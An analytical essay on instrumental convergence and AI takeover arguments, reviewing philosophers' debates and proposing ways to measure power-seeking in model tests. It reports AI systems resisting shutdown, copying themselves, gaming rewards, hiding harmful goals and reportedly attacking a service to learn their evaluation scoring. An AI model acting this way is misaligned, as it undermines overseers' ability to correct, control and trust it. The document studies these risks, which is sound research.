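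In his note, Turner recommends the work on retargetability as more realistic. In that work, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings would still produce agents that seek power. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they prove. Researchers can at least test it on small systems by training many agents with the rewards swapped around and counting how many avoid shutdown.

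## Judging whether an agent will pursue a convergent goal

A full tank would help the courier reach almost any destination, but she may not fill up if she is short of time or the only fuel nearby belongs to someone else. Bostrom argues from the claim that a goal would help an agent to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one that fears of an AI takeover depend on.

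- **Goal Realization.** Several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

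Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek control of the world, partly because they don't expect to get it and partly because most wouldn't want it.

### From helping to doing

An agent can fail to pursue something useful because it never considers it. A programming assistant might be able to work out, if somebody asked, that taking over more computers would slightly improve its chance of finishing a piece of software. But if training has shaped it to think about code whenever someone asks for code, the idea may never come up. Thorstad also mentions, but doesn't pursue, a doubt about whether goals and expected utility are a good way to describe artificial agents at all.

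Suppose an agent does notice its options and does maximise expected utility. Achieving its goal is worth u to it, and each unit of harm to other people costs it w. The value of an option is then

u × P(G | option) − w × harm

| Option | Chance of achieving the goal | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| Take paid work | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rob a bank | 0.80 | 1 |
| Take control of the world | 0.99 | 1,000 |

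In this example, more power always gives the agent a better chance of achieving its goal, whatever u and w are, but what it does depends on both. If u is 1, the agent takes paid work when w is above 0.2, robs the bank when w is between about 0.0002 and 0.2, and takes control of the world only when w is below about 0.0002.

Raising u has the same effect as lowering w. If w is 1, the agent robs the bank once its goal is worth more than 5, and takes control once its goal is worth more than about 5,260.

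Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to matter. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, so w is too low. In *rapid swamping*, it could value some achievable amount of its goal enough to outweigh the disempowerment, so u is too high. Only the ratio w/u affects the agent's choices in this model, so the two kinds lead to the same behaviour, though they may need different remedies. If the agent's goal has no upper limit, u can keep growing as the agent finds ways to achieve more, and it will eventually outweigh any fixed w.

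### Whether extreme resources promote most goals

Thorstad's bank robbery example does not count against Goal Realization. But Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even this weaker claim is false in the dangerous cases.

Philosophers have often argued that some reasons apply to people whatever they want. On a common reading, Kant thought that everyone has a reason to want a world in which people sometimes help each other, because everyone will sometimes need help. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which a reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life. Sharadin notes that these arguments have reassuring conclusions, such as that people have reason to cooperate. He sets out Bostrom's alarming version as follows:

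1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise. The second is plausible because an agent can trade resources it doesn't need for those it does, but we can't check it without knowing what "promotes" means. He thinks a conclusion that might justify banning a technology needs more support than intuitions about examples.

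If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the premise needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin uses the account he developed with Dellsén, on which doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal. In his example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. Brett therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but nobody needs to avoid him unless those are likely to be his only choices.

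The argument about resources has the same gap. Almost any agent does better by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between the two. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. The dangerous agent is one with a reason to acquire extreme rather than *moderate* resources, and he denies that most goals provide such a reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse by becoming extremely rich.

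The account based on fit, or how closely the world matches the goal, doesn't help Bostrom either. A world in which the buyer has an extra dollar is no closer to one in which he has gum. Extra resources improve the fit only if the goal itself involves having them. They may make the goal more *likely* to be achieved, but that is a claim about probability, which again needs a baseline.

In a footnote, Sharadin adds that Elson's account of promotion seems to undermine Bostrom's argument too, because acquiring extreme resources won't usually be better than everything else the agent could do. This looks like a mistake. Elson's test only requires an action to be better than the worst available option, and nearly every agent could do something worse for its goals than acquire resources. So on Elson's account the second premise is true and the conclusion follows. But the conclusion is no longer alarming,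 because the agent also has a reason to take almost every other available action. Sharadin thinks that dangerous convergent reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak.

As with the driver whose tank was nearly full, we can predict an agent's behaviour by comparing pursuit of the goal with the agent's best alternative. Sharadin is right that this alternative is usually having a moderate amount of resources rather than none.

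However, his gum example is weaker than it looks. The shop might have raised its price or be shut, and a millionaire could deal with either problem. Suppose the chance of getting gum is 0.98 with $1 and 0.99 with $1 million. The buyer still shouldn't try to make a million first, because he wants gum right now. But an agent that had no deadline and cared about nothing else might spend years raising its chance from 0.98 to 0.99. So an easy goal isn't automatically safe, and the buyer is harmless mostly because he is in a hurry and has other things to do.

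Tarsney proves that every agent with any preferences will choose more power, in the sense he calls interiority. This doesn't contradict Sharadin, because interiority can hold only if the agent can't yet guarantee any outcome. An agent that can already get what it wants for certain has nothing to gain from more power.

### Goals without a ceiling

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of π, where more computers always seem to help. Sharadin replies that Bostrom would have to show that most goals are like this. The objection is fair against a claim about all possible goals, but the goals that matter in practice are those of the systems people build, and a goal like "increase sales" has no obvious stopping point.

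Sharadin also replies that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not spend his life trying to get them. Trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones, and it can fail in worse ways.

This is the break-even condition for proxy goals again. Suppose a machine wants to calculate a record number of decimals. Its chance of doing so is 0.80 with moderate resources, which it can easily get, and 0.99 with extreme ones. If it tries for extreme resources and fails, people restrict what it can use and its chance drops to 0.20. It should try only if its chance of getting them is above

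(0.80 − 0.20)/(0.99 − 0.20) ≈ 0.76

A machine that would probably lose a bid for more resources should settle for a moderate amount, even if its goal is open-ended and it doesn't care about anyone. This protection weakens as machines become more capable, if failure would do them little harm, or if their prospects without more resources are poor. Tarsney likewise expects convergence to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

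### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list because an agent that changes its goal becomes less likely to achieve the original one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is about means, since it is supposed to hold for agents with any ends. But an agent that has given up a goal isn't means-irrational for not pursuing it, because it no longer has that goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* draws a related distinction between what somebody has reason to do and what it would be rationally coherent for them to do. Someone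 who wants an end but refuses the means is incoherent, and one way to fix this is to drop the end.

An online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* uses the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Southan says that she fails by the standard of "the goal" but never by the standard of "her goal", because she no longer has that goal by Tuesday.

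One critic objects that an agent still has its goal when it decides whether to preserve it. In the critic's example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one.

Southan and his co-authors agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to ensure she will lack the means to her goal. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because once she abandons the goal, she no longer has it and so can't fail to achieve it. The critic answers that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she refuses a necessary means. This seems right. If she threw away her only brush on the first day, the irrational act would be throwing it away, not lacking it on the second day.

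Other commenters ask which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose a machine will make 10 paperclips today whatever it does, but can change the goal it will pursue tomorrow. The table shows how it would score each option under three rules.

| Tomorrow's goal | Count only today | Judge both days by today's goal | Judge each day by that day's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips (it makes 10) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
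| Cakes (it makes 10) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Specks of dust (it collects 1,000) | 10 | 10 | 1,010 |

A machine has a reason to keep today's goal only if it judges both today and tomorrow by that goal, as Gallow's Sia does. A machine that judges each day by the goal it has that day would switch to whatever goal is easiest to achieve, which would make it useless for most purposes.

Southan says that his argument doesn't depend on a short-sighted agent or on one that wants easier goals. An agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard the failure of that goal as irrelevant at times when it no longer has it. Ronya would then expect no relevant failures whether she keeps her goal or abandons it. But the options tie only if she counts failures. If she counts successes, keeping the goal gets her one slice of cake and abandoning it gets her none. (Southan himself says that cake isn't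 the best case for the argument.)

Some critics doubt that something counts as a goal if the agent can drop it without minding. They think a goal includes a desire, which would stop the agent from deciding to abandon the goal. Southan prefers a broader definition, in which a final goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence might not care about its goals the way people do.

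He also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he makes no prediction about what agents will do. The timing problem is therefore an objection only to deriving Goal Pursuit from rationality alone, not to Goal Realization.

One critic gives other reasons to expect AI systems to protect their goals. People roughly judge the future by their present values, current models seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't judge the future this way. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that the argument depends on a superintelligence resembling people or present-day AI, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about machines of any kind.

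Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal won't always protect that goal. If it has one step left, and the new goal would lead it to take the same step, it loses nothing by changing goals.

### The case for expecting misaligned agents to seek power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an agent that behaves in unintended ways because of problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things being equal. His reason, in a passage Tarsney quotes, is that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". This argument doesn't depend on any claim about most possible goals.

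Carlsmith places this inside a longer argument about what will happen by 2070, which Thorstad presents in six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
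5. The problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Proponents of the argument have a good answer to the bank robbery example. Thorstad cares about other people, so he doesn't rob banks, but the third step is a reason to expect that some AI agents won't care enough. The values that restrain most people come from upbringing and shared human nature, and developers have to find another way to give them to a machine.

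Developers can fail in several ways. They may reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one, for example, rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when it let go, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and then let it fall. The system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. One agent learned to chop trees quickly where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests elsewhere. A system with a harmful goal may also have a reason to hide it.

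Tarsney adds that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, so developers can't rely on a capable system to work out which goals it should have. If agents tend to seek power by default, developers will also find it hard to be very confident, before a new system is deployed, that training has removed the tendency. An agent that still had it might disempower people to protect its own power. Or it might gain power and use it to achieve a goal that leaves no room for people.

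Carlsmith's argument also requires only that *some* systems seek power in harmful ways. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Systems with similar training aren't independent, which lowers the chance of at least one failure but raises the chance that many fail together.

But all six steps have to hold. If each were 80% likely given the steps before it, the conclusion would be about 26% likely. That is too low to justify predicting a catastrophe, but extremely high for a risk of this kind.

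Thorstad mainly replies that the failures have to be far worse than the known examples suggest. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. He expects capable systems with broad training to misunderstand their goals less often and less badly. He tests this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this sole aim and to say whether it would consider infecting everyone. It answered that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

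GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that such models wouldn't misread the request in the way Russell describes. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because a model can describe the right values without acting on them. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. The remaining concern is that a machine could understand what people want but not care enough about it.

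He is more convincing when he says that no known case of a misgeneralised goal is nearly severe enough. Many of those cases involve very simple systems, but capable systems can also do unintended harm for instrumental reasons. OpenAI's agents did so if METR is right that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. That attack is better evidence for Goal Pursuit than the tree-cutting agent, though it is far from an attempt to control humanity.

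### What rates from model tests can show

A more systematic test is to give trained models many tasks in which power would help them and count how often they seek it. The result can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the shutdown experiments, for example, a sentence or two of instructions took some models from nearly always resisting shutdown to almost never resisting it.

A prompt that tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs largely removes the competing goals that separate Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. In the earlier formula, this means telling the model to act as if w/u were close to 0. If the model then copies itself to another computer, we learn that it can see why this would help and is willing to act as the prompt directs, but not how often it would copy itself when given a task without that instruction.

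To find that out, an experimenter could vary both the wording and whether the copy is any use. The figures below are invented.

| How the prompt states the goal | Copies itself when this helps | Copies itself when this is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "At all costs" | 40% | 10% |
| As an ordinary request | 12% | 10% |

The model copies itself 10% of the time even when copying serves no purpose, perhaps because it is confused or because the scenario suggests it. Making copying useful raises the rate by 30 percentage points, to 40%, under the extreme prompt, but by only 2 points under the ordinary one. Reporting only the 40% would therefore overstate how often this model seeks to survive as a means to its goal.

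Reading thousands of transcripts takes people a long time, so researchers may have another model judge them. Suppose 4% of transcripts really contain power-seeking, and the grader flags 90% of these but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It then reports a rate of

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.132

This is more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the flagged transcripts are harmless. If people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, they can estimate the grader's errors and correct for them:

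true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate)

With these numbers, that is (0.132 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.04. Comparisons between models are a little safer, because if the grader's error rates are the same for each model, they don't change which model has the higher rate. But the error rates may differ. A model that writes out more of its reasoning gives the grader more text to wrongly flag, and a grader may flag a model less often if that model's writing resembles its own.

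A corrected rate still doesn't measure how much harm the model would accept to reach its goal, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about. An experimenter could measure this by keeping the usefulness of a forbidden means fixed and gradually increasing its harm until the model stops using it. Suppose the means adds 0.2 to the chance of success, and the model stops once the harm exceeds 4 units. At that point 0.2u equals 4w, so w/u is 0.05. In the earlier table, an agent with that ratio would rob the bank but wouldn't take over the world.

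This extrapolation assumes that the model weighs large harms in proportion to small ones. It might instead rule out any action that would cause a catastrophe, or fail to take a catastrophe seriously because it doesn't believe the scenario is real.
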